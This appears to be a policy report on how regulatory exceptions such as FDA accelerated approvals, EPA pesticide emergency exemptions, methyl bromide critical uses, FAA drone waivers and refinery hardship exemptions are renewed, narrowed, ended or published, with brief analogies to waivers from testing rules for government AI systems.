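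Other old cases remain open. In 2016 the FDA approved Exondys 51, which is meant to help boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy produce a missing muscle protein. The boys in the trials produced less than 1 percent of the normal amount, and key FDA staff thought at least 10 percent was needed to predict a benefit. The manufacturer, Sarepta, missed its deadline for confirmatory data but was still selling the drug in 2026.

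The same weakness affects safety studies outside accelerated approval. In 2021 the FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for a group of rare autoimmune diseases, on condition that the manufacturer study its safety for several more years. Hilzenrath (2026) reported in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that the manufacturer had enrolled only 21 of a planned 300 patients by the autumn of 2025. Liver damage was one of the risks the study was supposed to measure, and the FDA had meanwhile identified dozens of cases with a possible or probable link to the drug.

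### Emergency use authorisation

An emergency use authorisation lets people use a medical product that the FDA has not approved, or use an approved one in a new way. Before the FDA can issue an authorisation, a cabinet secretary must determine that there is an emergency or a significant potential for one, and the HHS secretary must then declare that the circumstances justify emergency authorisations. ASPR's *Declaration That Circumstances Exist Justifying an Authorization* (2026), from the HHS office for emergency preparedness, followed a finding by Defense Secretary Hegseth that US forces faced, or might soon face, a heightened risk of chemical, biological or similar attack.

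An authorisation normally lasts until the FDA revokes it or the HHS secretary ends the declaration. It does not depend on the better-known "public health emergency", which HHS declares under a different law and which ended for COVID-19 in May 2023. In March 2023, HHS's *COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorization Declaration* (2023) amended the determination behind the COVID-19 authorisations so that a significant potential for an emergency was enough to support them. A virus that is still circulating nearly always has that potential, so the condition did little in practice to limit how long the authorisations could last.

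But officials can end an open-ended exception quickly. On 28 March 2020 the FDA authorised two malaria drugs, hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, for some hospital patients with COVID-19. It revoked the authorisation on 15 June, 79 days later. By then a large British trial had found that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths, and doctors had reported serious heart rhythm problems. The authorisation covered supplies from the national stockpile, and the federal agency that had requested it also asked the FDA to revoke it. Unlike in the Makena case, no company had sales to defend and the FDA did not need to hold a hearing.

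The wider COVID-19 declarations lasted much longer. On 29 June 2026 the HHS secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., determined that they were no longer justified. The department's reason was that approved treatments were broadly available, according to *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026), a summary by the law firm Goodwin. The declarations for devices, which include tests and masks, end on 26 December 2026, almost seven years after the first of them. The declaration for drugs and biological products ends on 29 June 2027. Products in both groups can stay in use until those dates unless the FDA revokes their authorisations sooner. The FDA had already revoked the emergency authorisations for the Pfizer, Moderna and Novavax vaccines in August 2025, and gave notice in the Federal Register (2025) that October.

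Kennedy said the decision would reinforce confidence that emergency powers are "temporary and targeted", according to Respiratory Therapy. The notice periods of six months and a year give manufacturers time to seek regular approval and hospitals time to find substitutes, which makes it easier for an official to end an exception that people have relied on for years.

### Why officials hesitate

People come to depend on an exception. In BioPharma Boardroom's *Covis Statement on FDA Decision to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2023), Makena's manufacturer described the drug as the only approved treatment of its kind. The FDA met stronger resistance over Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The confirmatory trial missed its main goal, but the FDA gave Elevidys regular approval for children who could walk and accelerated approval for those who could not. After several patients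 died of liver failure, the FDA demanded that its maker, Sarepta, stop shipping it. Parents campaigned to get it back, and the FDA allowed treatment to resume for patients who could walk.

Proof of harm also takes time. A surrogate measure predicts a drug's benefits but not its risks. Many of the patients are already very ill, so doctors may blame the disease for a death that the drug caused. Sometimes the evidence is unclear even after the trial. In 2024 confirmatory trials of Ocaliva, a drug for a chronic liver disease, failed to show that it prevented deaths or liver transplants, though a comparison with untreated patients outside the trials was more favorable. The FDA refused regular approval but left the accelerated approval in place while it considered more data. In 2025, after finding further safety problems, it asked the manufacturer to withdraw the drug.

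The company profits from delay, because sales continue and an unfinished trial cannot fail. The official also has a reason to delay. Patients who lose a drug can blame the official who withdrew it, but patients who take a useless drug may never find out that it didn't help them, so an official who does nothing is unlikely to face a complaint.

### The case against a hard cutoff

If approvals lapsed automatically, patients could lose a good drug only because its trial ran late. Trials can run late for reasons unrelated to the drug. A company may change hands, or doctors may adopt a new standard treatment that makes the original comparison obsolete. For rare diseases, there may be too few patients. Forzinity, which received accelerated approval in September 2025, treats Barth syndrome, a genetic disorder that affects fewer than 150 Americans.

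A failed trial can also understate a drug's benefit. If patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their cancer worsens, as some trials allow, the difference in survival shrinks. The FDA calls an approval "dangling" if it continues after the confirmatory trial has failed to show a benefit. FDA's *Project Confirm* explains that a drug with a dangling approval may stay on the market during a second trial if patients still need it and there are reasons for the first trial's result.

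The benefits of early access are large but very uneven. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated that about 179,000 Medicare patients received cancer drugs early under approvals granted from 2012 to 2020, and gained about 76,000 years of life. Three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68 percent of the gain. Fewer than half of the patients received a drug for a use in which it was shown to prolong survival, and 17 percent for a use that was later withdrawn. A cutoff that ended one of those three approvals could therefore lose more years of life than one that ended dozens of the others.

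However, drugs with a high clinical benefit tend to be confirmed sooner. China's drug regulator proposed a general four-year limit for confirmatory trials in 2023, and figures from Tibau and colleagues give a rough idea of what would happen if approvals lapsed after that long. Of the 102 uses that eventually gained regular approval, half did so within 3.1 years, but a quarter took more than 4.8 years. A four-year cutoff would therefore have interrupted between a quarter and half of them. Of the 46 uses whose confirmatory trials showed a high clinical benefit, three-quarters had regular approval within 3.4 years, so the cutoff would have interrupted at most 11. Uses with less benefit took a median of 3.9 years, and the cutoff would have interrupted nearly half of them.

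This exercise assumes that companies would have behaved the same way under a cutoff, but some would probably have hurried and others might not have developed the drug at all. It also shows that even a fairly generous limit would cut off some valuable drugs. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* argues for deadlines fitted to each drug, noting that the FDA allowed more than five years for about a third of the confirmatory trials in the study.

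A strict cutoff would also give companies more reason to avoid accelerated approval. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a study which found that most approvals of adult cancer drugs over two decades were regular approvals for additional uses that relied on surrogate measures. Some surrogates are reliable enough to justify regular approval. But if accelerated approvals expired automatically, companies would push harder for regular approval on the same evidence, a form of upstream reclassification.

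### When an exception should lapse

For accelerated approval, the evidence supports making approvals lapse by default, on a date fitted to the trial and with a chance of extension. The company controls the trial and profits from delay, and a late trial is more likely to involve a drug of low benefit. To withdraw a drug now, officials have to overcome all the pressures that kept Makena on sale. If approvals lapsed, a company with a good reason for delay would have to explain it. The renewal test would matter a great deal, because if any company could get an extension, the exception would be open-ended again. The evidence for this default is indirect, since the studies compare fast and slow trials under one legal system, and none compares drugs whose approvals lapse automatically with drugs whose approvals don't.

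Letting an exception continue past its expiry date is the better default if ending it suddenly would cause serious harm and any harm from the exception itself would show up quickly. A hospital shouldn't lose its only working ventilators because an official forgot to sign an extension. Where patients are already taking a drug, the FDA could also let the approval lapse for new patients while existing ones continue under supervision. That would protect the people who depend on the drug and stop the number of users from growing.

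Whether an exception should lapse or continue by default depends on the AI system. An agency that uses face recognition before finishing its tests controls how fast the testing goes, and people the system misidentifies may never learn why officials stopped them. That exception should lapse. But if an untested flood-warning model has replaced a broken one, switching it off on a fixed date could leave a town with no warning. Its exception should continue until a tested replacement is ready, with someone outside the agency checking its forecasts against actual river levels.

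## How should exceptions be renewed, narrowed or turned into rules?

An expiry date limits an exception only if officials sometimes refuse to renew it. Suppose an exception runs for two years, and officials renew it with probability *q* each time it expires. On average it will last 1/(1 − *q*) terms, or 2/(1 − *q*) years. That is four years if *q* is 0.5 and 20 years if *q* is 0.9.

| Chance of renewal | Average life | Chance of lasting more than 20 years | Number eventually in force |
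|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 4 years | 0.1 percent | 40 |
| 70 percent | 6.7 years | 3 percent | 67 |
| 90 percent | 20 years | 35 percent | 200 |
| 99 percent | 200 years | 90 percent | 2,000 |

The last column assumes that officials grant ten new exceptions every year. If they renew 90 percent of exceptions instead of 50 percent, five times as many will eventually be in force.

A high renewal rate does not prove that officials are careless. Suppose 50 exceptions have a lasting cause and a 90 percent chance of renewal each time, while another 50 have a passing cause and a 50 percent chance. Officials renew 70 percent of the 100 exceptions the first time. By the sixth renewal the rate is 88 percent, because nearly all the exceptions with passing causes have ended. Old exceptions therefore tend to be those with lasting causes, and for those the regulator has to decide whether the rule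 itself is right.

### Emergency exemptions for pesticides

A company may sell a pesticide in the United States only for uses the EPA has registered, such as spraying a particular crop. Section 18 of the federal pesticide law lets the EPA exempt state and federal agencies from this requirement in an emergency. Growers cannot apply themselves, so they go through their state's agriculture department. In February 2026, for example, officials in Arkansas and Missouri asked the EPA to let rice growers use an unregistered weedkiller, tetflupyrolimet. Environmental and health groups objected, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA Urged to Block Pesticide Over 'Forever Chemical' Concerns* (2026).

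The EPA's *Pesticide Emergency Exemptions* defines an emergency as an "urgent, non-routine situation" that requires a pesticide. Most requests are for "specific" exemptions, which are usually meant to prevent a significant economic loss and last up to a year. Exemptions to keep out an invasive pest can last three years. The EPA checks whether the emergency is real and assesses the risks to consumers, workers and wildlife.

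When a state asks for a specific exemption again, the EPA also considers the pesticide's progress toward ordinary registration. If the manufacturer has not filed a complete application after three years of exemptions, or five for some minor crops, the EPA presumes under its regulations that progress has been inadequate. But officials only have to give this presumption "due consideration", so they can still renew the exemption.

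### Thirteen years of emergency on peanut farms

The progress requirement did little to stop renewals in its early years. Congress's audit office told a House subcommittee that in fiscal year 1990 the EPA considered 66 requests for uses that had already had exemptions for more than three years, and denied one (Guerrero, 1991, *EPA's Repeat Emergency Exemptions May Provide Potential for Abuse*).

One of the pesticides was DCNA, which protects peanuts from a fungus. Virginia first got an exemption for it in 1977 and Oklahoma in 1978. In 1984 the head of the EPA's pesticide office wrote that another exemption was "very doubtful", and the next year the agency refused Oklahoma because a registered product was available. That product did not work well enough alone, so the EPA granted an exemption in 1986, but warned that it would not grant another without several key safety tests. In 1987 it refused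 Oklahoma again, then reversed itself within the year without any new information, even though a cancer study in mice was still missing. By 1990 the EPA had concluded that the manufacturers were not trying in good faith to register DCNA, yet it granted exemptions to Oklahoma and Texas because peanut growers would otherwise lose a lot of money. Both states applied again in 1991, for a thirteenth year.

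Guerrero blamed vague criteria. The EPA had never defined a "complete application", and its definition of an emergency did not clearly exclude problems that came back every year. Repeated exemptions also gave companies that put off paying for safety tests an advantage over competitors that had paid for them.

Renewals also weakened the evidence for later renewals. To estimate what growers would lose without a pesticide, EPA analysts wanted five years of figures on costs, yields and prices. After several years of exemptions, there were no recent crops grown without the pesticide, so the analysts had to use old data. A regulator can avoid this by requiring growers to leave a few plots untreated. The EPA already had the power to require this but had seldom used it, according to its *Pesticides; Emergency Exemption Process Revisions* (2006).

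### A shorter form for later years

That 2006 rule made renewal easier. A state that received a specific exemption one year can usually rely on the same data the next if it certifies that the emergency continues. The EPA calls this "re-certification", but this report uses the term for a stricter process that requires fresh proof that the grounds for the exception still hold. *Emergency Exemptions and State Registrations* (Gaines, 2025) lists what a state's short application must now contain. The state must certify that last year's information is still accurate, apart from any changes it identifies, and that it knows of no other workable way to control the pest. It must also describe progress towards registration and report how much pesticide growers used the previous year.

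The EPA had proposed to allow the short form only in the second and third years. Growers, states and manufacturers objected that registration often takes longer than three years, especially for minor crops, and the agency dropped the limit because any fixed number of years would be arbitrary. Thirteen environmental groups opposed the short form altogether, arguing that a problem that recurs every year is routine and that exemptions should become harder to get each time. The EPA replied that states would reapply anyway and that a short application was no more likely to succeed than a long one. In a three-year trial of the short form, the agency had decided requests in 8 to 14 days on average.

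The short form makes sense in the second year, when the data are recent and little is likely to have changed, but less so by the eighth, when the estimate of losses may still come from the original application. The EPA can require a full application at any time, but an official has to decide to do so. Requiring one automatically every third year would still avoid most of the extra paperwork and would not bar growers from applying again.

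### What the Inspector General found

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Measures and Management Controls Needed to Improve EPA's Pesticide Emergency Exemption Process* (2018) found that the programme, which was handling about 140 applications a year, officially measured its performance only by the average number of days it took to review an application. The EPA did not report whether exempted uses later gained registration. Its public database left out the acreage treated, although states had to give the EPA that figure. The staff's operating procedures had remained an unfinished draft for ten years.

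EPA staff suggested that a fall in applications showed the exemption programme was working. The EPA Office of Inspector General replied that the number of applications did not measure risks or benefits. Its auditors did not evaluate the science or the individual decisions, so they could not say whether the exemptions had done any harm.

The EPA at first rejected measuring outcomes as neither appropriate nor feasible, arguing that every exemption must meet the same safety standard as a registration. But in December 2018 it promised a measure by June 2020 and suggested counting the exemptions that turn into registrations (EPA, 2018). The acting inspector general accepted the plan three months later (Sheehan (2019), in *Acceptance of Planned Corrective Actions for Office of Inspector General Report*). Counting registrations this way would show whether exemptions end, but every registration would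 count as a success, even if the pesticide should never have been used on the crop.

### Can an emergency last ten years?

The brown marmorated stink bug, an invasive insect, damages fruit in mid-Atlantic orchards. In June 2014, the EPA gave Virginia's growers an exemption to spray it with bifenthrin, which is highly toxic to bees (Virginia Cooperative Extension, *Bifenthrin Section 18 approved for apple, peach and nectarine in Virginia*, 2014). The EPA renewed the exemption in August 2021. By 2022, Virginia and four other states had received bifenthrin exemptions for ten years in a row, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *'Emergency' Loophole Used to OK Highly Toxic Pesticide for 10th Straight Year* (2022).

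The Center for Biological Diversity's *Petition for Rulemaking to Limit Specific Emergency Exemptions to Two Years* (2020) counted 170 bifenthrin exemptions between 2010 and mid-2019. All but seven were for emergencies that lasted at least six years. The Center, a conservation group, asked the EPA to allow no more than two years of specific exemptions in any ten-year period.

The EPA holds that an emergency can continue for as long as growers have no effective remedy, because it compares their situation with the one before the problem began. When it approved another insecticide, dinotefuran, against the stink bug, it cited extensive losses of fruit. By that reasoning, an insect that settles permanently can cause a permanent emergency. Under the Center's proposal, the emergency would end after two years even if growers still had no remedy. The growers' losses are real, but they do not show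 whether regular spraying is safe enough. The registration process exists to answer that question, so renewal should depend mostly on whether the company and the EPA are getting closer to an answer.

Two years is probably too short for that. The Center for Biological Diversity points out that the EPA takes about 16 to 18 months to decide on a new food use, but that period starts only when the application arrives. For minor crops, a publicly funded research programme often has to produce the data first. In 2006 the EPA put the schedule for the programme's most urgent projects at 30 months and its own review at up to 22, for a total of up to 52 months. Even with no delays, a two-year limit could have left growers without the pesticide for more than two years.

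The EPA can also cause the delay. The Center for Biological Diversity reported that Syngenta applied in 2017 to register thiamethoxam for use on rice, and that the agency had not decided nearly five years later. Meanwhile, growers in Arkansas used the pesticide under an exemption. A better limit would set separate deadlines for ordering the tests, finishing them, filing the application and deciding on it. The exemption would end if the company missed a deadline, but could continue on a limited acreage if the EPA missed one.

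Renewals take staff time, and an overworked office may approve them without much thought. US states can register extra uses of a pesticide to meet a "special local need". The EPA used to encourage states to put expiry dates on the labels for these uses, but in December 2025 Gaines told them that it no longer recommends dates for most, because they had caused tracking errors and much extra work. A regulator with few staff may do better to give low-risk exceptions long terms and spend its time on the dangerous ones.

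### How the critical uses of methyl bromide ended

The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, used a more demanding renewal process for methyl bromide. Growers injected this gas into the soil before planting strawberries, tomatoes and other valuable crops, and companies fumigated grain stores and mills with it. Because the gas destroys ozone, the parties brought it under the treaty in 1992, and the United States ended ordinary production and imports on 1 January 2005.

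Countries could still seek exemptions for "critical" uses. To qualify, a use had to have no technically and economically feasible alternative, and losing methyl bromide had to threaten a significant market disruption, according to EPA's *Methyl Bromide*. In the United States, growers and food companies applied to the EPA, and the government nominated the uses it supported. The treaty's Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee, a panel of specialists, reviewed the alternatives and recommended an amount. The parties then decided how much to authorise, and the EPA wrote a rule to permit it. Each round took up to three years.

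The table shows the amounts the parties authorised for the United States as a share of the roughly 25,500 tonnes it used in 1991. The figures to 2012 come from EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, and the later ones follow from the parties' decisions.

| Year | Share of 1991 use authorised |
|---|---|
| 2005 | 37 percent |
| 2006 | 32 percent |
| 2007 | 26 percent |
| 2008 | 21 percent |
| 2009 | 16.7 percent |
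| 2010 | 12.7 percent |
| 2011 | 8.1 percent |
| 2012 | 4.0 percent |
| 2013 | 2.2 percent |
| 2014 | 1.7 percent |
| 2015 | 1.5 percent |
| 2016 | 0.9 percent |
| 2017 onwards | None |

In every year to 2012, the parties authorised between 0.6 and 3 percentage points less than the United States had nominated. Authorisations declined mostly because the United States nominated less, with its nominations falling from 39 percent in 2005 to 4.6 percent in 2012. In 2016, the last year for which the EPA (2015) and the parties allowed any critical uses, only California strawberry growers and producers of dry-cured pork still had them.

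This process differed from the pesticide exemptions in ways that probably helped. Applicants had to justify a specific quantity, so the parties could reduce an exemption without abolishing it. Specialists from outside the applicant's government judged whether alternatives existed, and other countries had to approve the exemption. Growers could also see the permitted amounts falling each year, which gave them a reason to try something else. But the record doesn't show how much of the decline was due to the procedure and how much to better alternatives, which might have reduced demand even under a laxer procedure.

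### Did the uses end or change category?

The critical-use figures leave out a large use of methyl bromide, the quarantine and pre-shipment treatments that kill pests on traded goods. The parties exempted these treatments when they brought methyl bromide under the treaty. UNEP's *Methyl bromide* explains that they thought no alternatives existed for such a wide range of treatments. The phase-out has never capped them. The North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) puts their worldwide use of methyl bromide at about 10,000 tonnes a year, roughly unchanged for more than 25 years. Agricultural trade grew over that period, so the amount per unit of trade may have fallen.

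Some uses could fall into either category. The United States lets certain nurseries fumigate soil as a quarantine treatment if their plants must be free of pests before shipment, while Australia and Canada have applied for critical-use exemptions for strawberry nurseries. Similar work can therefore be counted as a critical use in one country but not in another, as would happen if uses were reclassified upstream.

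Reclassification probably explains only a small part of the American decline. The United States was allowed about 9,500 tonnes for critical uses in 2005. If all of that had moved into the quarantine category, worldwide quarantine use would have nearly doubled. It stayed about level, so most of the critical use must have ended, unless other countries cut their quarantine use by a similar amount. But a total of "about 10,000 tonnes" could easily hide a shift of a few hundred tonnes, and the entire US authorisation for 2016 was about 235. The fall from 37 percent to 2 or 3 percent is therefore good evidence that growers stopped using methyl bromide, while the final drop to zero is much weaker evidence.

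Stocks also make the figures slightly harder to interpret. In August 2005 the EPA (2005) moved to allow another 611 tonnes of methyl bromide for critical uses, all of which companies had produced or imported before the phase-out. Many growers switched to other toxic fumigants, such as chloropicrin, which helped the ozone layer but did not always make the work safer for farmworkers and their neighbours. Other countries kept some critical uses for longer, and the treaty's technical committee, MBTOC (2024), was still reviewing nominations in May 2024.

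### How night flights by drone became legal

When a regulator keeps granting the same exception because a rule is too strict, it can amend the rule so that nobody has to ask. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did this for night drone flights. Its first general rules for small commercial drones, which took effect in August 2016, banned flying at night, but an operator could apply for a waiver by explaining how it would fly safely in the dark. The FAA commonly required a flashing light visible from three miles away and training in how darkness can mislead a pilot's eyes.

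In 2019 the FAA proposed to lift its ban on flying drones at night. It had granted more than 1,200 night waivers by the end of 2017 and had received no reports of accidents under them. By the rule of three, the upper bound is about one reported accident for every 400 waivers. The rate per flight is unknown, because a waiver could cover any number of flights. Pilots also had to report an accident only if it caused serious injury, loss of consciousness or more than $500 of damage to other people's property, so near misses did not count. And the record covered only operators who had applied and satisfied the FAA, who were probably more careful than average.

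Since April 2021, the final rule has let any certified drone pilot fly at night after passing a test or completing training that covers night flying, if the drone carries the flashing light. The old night waivers ended within months. Operators can still apply for a waiver of the light requirement.

Turning the waivers into a rule was reasonable even though the safety record was thin. The FAA kept the main precautions from the waivers and applied them to everyone, including less careful pilots who might never have applied for one. Police can see whether a drone has the required light. A small-drone accident can be serious but is unlikely to hurt many people, and the FAA can tighten the rule if accidents increase. Had it kept the ban, it would have continued to review thousands of similar applications and attach much the same conditions to each.

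### When to end, narrow or convert an exception

An exception should end when the reason for it no longer applies, when evidence of serious harm outweighs that reason, or when the holder has failed to do work that it promised and could have done. The exception for DCNA met the last condition by 1990 at the latest. The peanut growers were not to blame for the missing tests, so the EPA could have allowed one or two more seasons on a shrinking acreage and announced that there would be no more after that.

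An exception should be narrowed when the reason for it holds for only some of the users, places or quantities it covers. The methyl bromide process narrowed exceptions well because the parties had to set an amount every year. An exception without a quantity is harder to reduce, so a regulator should decide at the start what to count, such as tonnes, acres, flights or people affected.

Turning an exception into a rule is appropriate when many unrelated applicants have the same good reason, the same conditions have worked for all of them, and the regulator has the evidence it would require for a new rule. The number of exceptions alone cannot establish this, but it can trigger a review. Gaines describes such a trigger for special local needs. Once 15 states have registered the same use, the EPA generally rejects further registrations and contacts the manufacturer, because a need shared by that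 many states is not really local. The review should be able to end the exception as well as convert it, because all 15 states may have registered a use that should not be allowed.

### How conversion can legalise rot

The insecticide sulfoxaflor shows how hard it can be to judge whether an exception should become a rule. The EPA began granting emergency exemptions for it in 2012. A federal appeals court cancelled its registration in 2015 because the EPA had too little data on the risk to bees, but the agency was still granting exemptions in June 2019, for cotton in 12 states and sorghum in 14. According to EPA's *Statement on Sulfoxaflor Section 18 Emergency Exemptions* (2019), growers had few other options, and some alternatives could take more than ten applications.

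Three weeks later the EPA registered sulfoxaflor for both crops and many others, and said it now had enough data to show the product was safe for people and bees. It argued that fewer applications meant less risk to other insects. In October 2020 the EPA asked a court to let it correct acknowledged mistakes in the registration while growers kept using the product. The environmental groups that had sued did not trust the EPA to do the review, and the court refused, as DTN's *Court Rejects EPA Review on Sulfoxaflor* (2021) reported. In December 2022 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the EPA had violated the Endangered Species Act, but it left the registration in place.

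Registration had an advantage over another year of exemptions because it required a fuller review and gave opponents one lasting decision to challenge. But by then growers had relied on the product for years, which made it harder to take away. A regulator can guard against this by asking whether it would adopt the new rule if it had never granted an exception. Past use supports turning an exception into a rule only if somebody measured what happened. If people are used to the exception or have spent money because of it, that may justify ending it gradually, but it is not evidence of safety.

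The same question applies when deciding whether to turn waivers of an AI testing rule into a change to the rule. Suppose 20 federal agencies obtain waivers from OMB's requirement to test high-impact AI before use. If each agency wanted to install a small update to a system it had already tested, OMB could reasonably amend the rule to require tests only of whatever the update might affect. If the agencies sought waivers because they had nobody to run the tests, the same amendment would be a mistake, since it would remove the waivers from the records while leaving the untested systems in use.

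## What should be published about exceptions, and does it help?

Outsiders can object to a careless renewal only if they know about the exception. For example, companies' emails asking for Clean Air Act exemptions became public only because journalists requested them. A regulator can publish seven kinds of information about its exceptions.

| What the regulator publishes | What people can do with it |
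|---|---|
| The request | Rivals and neighbours can dispute its facts before the decision |
| The criteria | Applicants can judge whether to apply, and legislators can object to the test |
| The decision, with reasons | Courts can check it against the criteria, and similar applicants can ask for equal treatment |
| The conditions | Affected people can report a holder that breaks them |
| The running total | Legislators can see whether exceptions are overtaking the rule |
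| Classification decisions | Auditors can look for cases wrongly moved outside the rule |
| The covered population | Anyone can turn a count of exceptions into a rate |

Rivals are often the most effective readers of published exceptions, because they understand the industry and lose money when a competitor escapes a cost. They can also sue, and judges cannot examine an exception until somebody brings a case. People who live near a plant, or whom an AI system has misidentified, may have more at stake but less expertise. They need to know where an exception applies and what its holder promised in return. Legislators seldom read individual decisions, but they may notice if the number of exceptions doubles in a year.

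### The hardship test for small refineries

The US renewable fuel rule is a useful case because the EPA once hid everything about its exceptions and now publishes a good deal. The rule requires refiners and importers of petrol and diesel to make sure a set share of the fuel supply is renewable fuel, such as ethanol made from maize. They use tradeable credits to prove they have complied. Each gallon of renewable fuel comes with a credit, and a refinery that does no blending can buy credits from companies with a surplus.

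Congress exempted small refineries through 2010. A refinery is small if it processes an average of no more than 75,000 barrels of crude oil a day, even if a multinational owns it. Refineries that received the exemption can ask the EPA to extend it because of "disproportionate economic hardship", which the law does not define. The law calls the extension an exemption, but it works as a waiver because each refinery has to apply, normally for one year at a time.

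The Department of Energy scores the applications using a method from 2011. One part of the score measures whether the rule affects a refinery more than it affects competitors, for instance because the refinery cannot blend fuel itself. The other part measures whether compliance threatens the refinery's viability.

The EPA has repeatedly changed how much of an exemption a refinery gets for a given score. A profitable refinery that cannot blend passes only the first part. In the early years it got no exemption, because the EPA required both parts. In December 2015 Congress told the Department of Energy to recommend a half exemption for refineries that passed either part, and for 2018 the EPA turned such recommendations into full exemptions. In 2022 the refinery would have got nothing, because the EPA had decided that all refineries recover the cost of credits through their fuel prices. It would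 normally get half under the approach the EPA has used since August 2025, which is described in *August 31, 2026 Decisions on Petitions for RFS Small Refinery Exemptions* (2026).

### Decisions that outsiders could not see

The EPA granted refineries seven or eight exemptions a year for 2013 to 2015, then 19 for 2016, 35 for 2017 and 31 for 2018. The 2018 exemptions covered more than 13 billion gallons of fuel, when the country produced 207 billion gallons of petrol and diesel. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Advanced Biofuels Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2019), the EPA treated the whole of each decision as confidential business information, including the refinery's name, the outcome and the reasons.

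Biofuel producers sell less when refineries are exempt, but they learned only from press reports in April 2018 that exemptions had increased. Their trade association sued the next month. About three months later, the EPA began to publish yearly totals of applications received, granted, denied and withdrawn, but it still gave no names or reasons. In 2019 the court described "a troubling picture of intentionally shrouded and hidden agency law", but it dismissed the case because the association had challenged a trend rather than a particular decision.

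Outsiders learned of the looser test partly by luck. The EPA explained it when refusing an exemption to a West Virginia refinery, which then sued. The agency did not publish a general account of the test until August 2019.

A refused applicant knows about the refusal and has a reason to fight it, but a wrongful grant goes unchallenged unless somebody else finds out. Biofuel producers challenged three of the EPA's refinery exemptions, and the Tenth Circuit (2020) accepted that the exemptions had injured them and ruled against the EPA. The Supreme Court reversed part of that ruling in 2021, holding that a refinery did not need an unbroken run of past exemptions to get another.

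Secrecy may also have distorted what Congress heard. Congress relaxed the test in 2015 in response to concerns that the EPA was too strict. Refineries could complain when the EPA refused them exemptions, but biofuel producers could not point to exemptions that looked too generous.

### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Renewable Fuel Standard* (2022) found that neither the EPA nor the Department of Energy had written procedures for handling exemption applications. EPA officials explained that they had at first expected the exemptions to last only a couple of years. Representatives of 11 refineries could not tell why their applications had received the scores they did. GAO's auditors could not consistently work out the reasons for the scores either, or always follow how the EPA had reached its final decisions.

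The Department of Energy scored 11 measures but had no scoring guidance for three of them, which together determined half of its recommendation. It had also never collected the same information from larger refineries, so it had no baseline for judging whether small refineries' hardship was disproportionate. The EPA missed its 90-day deadline in 190 of 214 decisions. One refinery received its exemption ten business days before the credits it had bought were due to expire, and said it lost $16 million on them.

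Publishing these files would have exposed the inconsistency, but refineries still would not have known what they had to prove. Requiring the EPA to publish its criteria in advance would have helped more, because the agency would have had to decide what they were.

### Names without reasons

Two biofuel associations used the public records law to obtain 72 decisions covering 2015 to 2017. The EPA hid the refinery's location in 34 of them, and in 26 of those it also hid the name. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Renewable Fuels Association and Growth Energy v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2021) upheld most of the redactions. After privately reading the refineries' claims, the judge accepted that applying for hardship relief can itself signal weakness, which may affect a refinery's access to credit and the contract terms its customers will accept.

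*Court opinions issued Feb. 4, 2021* (Blutstein, 2021) reports that the judge also thought information a company keeps private should generally count as confidential unless the government has expressly said otherwise. The EPA did so in July 2022. Under the regulation, eCFR's *Availability of information; confidentiality of information*, a company can no longer claim confidentiality for its name, the refinery's location, the date and purpose of the request, the period it covers, or the outcome and its conditions, but the list does not include the reasons.

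Refineries that apply now know that EPA will publish their names. Earlier applicants had no such warning, and the table in EPA's *RFS Small Refinery Exemptions* lists only applications submitted since the change. Trade reporters use the data. For example, Voegele (2025), in *EPA*, named a Californian refinery that had applied for exemptions covering three different years.

The EPA decided a backlog of 175 applications in August 2025, and the EPA has since issued three smaller batches.

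| Date of decisions | Applications | Full exemption | Half exemption | Denied | Ineligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 175 | 63 | 77 | 28 | 7 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 August 2026 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 31 August 2026 | 34 | 18 | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 231 | 84 | 102 | 33 | 12 |

The EPA granted 186 of the 231 applications (81 percent) in full or in part. Ineligible applications should be counted separately. In the batch covered by EPA's *August 3, 2026 Decisions on Petitions for RFS Small Refinery Exemptions* (2026), the agency granted only half of the applications but denied none on the merits.

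Separate reporting also makes the eligibility test easier to examine. On 31 August 2026 the EPA rejected one refinery because it had processed too much oil in 2025, and another because it had never sent the letter needed to claim the original exemption. Applicants can contest such findings. The D.C. Circuit overturned an EPA denial based on eligibility in a case over the Krotz Springs refinery. Sidley (2026), the law firm that brought the case, said obligations worth tens of millions of dollars were at stake.

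The EPA named all 34 refineries in its latest batch of exemption decisions. Of the five that belong to HF Sinclair, one received a full exemption, two received half exemptions, one was denied and one was found ineligible. Rivals can see these results but not the Department of Energy scores that explain them, which are in confidential appendices. The EPA says it also considered each refinery's particular circumstances but that this did not change any decision, so the scores settled every eligible case.

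The published names let critics ask better questions. *Biofuel groups react to EPA refinery exemptions* (Little Apple Post, 2026) reported that Emily Skor, who heads the biofuel association Growth Energy, questioned whether companies with strong or record earnings should qualify. But without the scores, no one outside government can establish whether a particular exemption was a mistake.

### Did publication change the decisions?

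The evidence cannot show whether disclosure changed the number or quality of exemptions. The EPA went from granting few exemptions to granting many while it kept its decisions secret, and from granting none to granting many after it began publishing them.

| Year the exemption covers | Exemptions granted | What the EPA made public when it decided |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2015 | 7 or 8 a year | Nothing |
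| 2016 and 2017 | 19, then 35 | Almost nothing |
| 2018 | 31 | Totals and the test |
| 2019 to 2021, as decided in 2022 | None | Totals and detailed general reasoning |
| 2025 | 29 | The test, names and outcomes, but not scores |

Too much else changed at the same time, including the president, the instructions from Congress and the court rulings. The applications for 2019 show how much the legal test matters. The EPA refused all of them in 2022, then granted all 29 that it decided in August 2025, and it published its general reasoning both times.

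To measure quality, reviewers would have to score a sample of applications from before and after July 2022 without knowing the dates or the original results. GAO did its audit too early to make that comparison.

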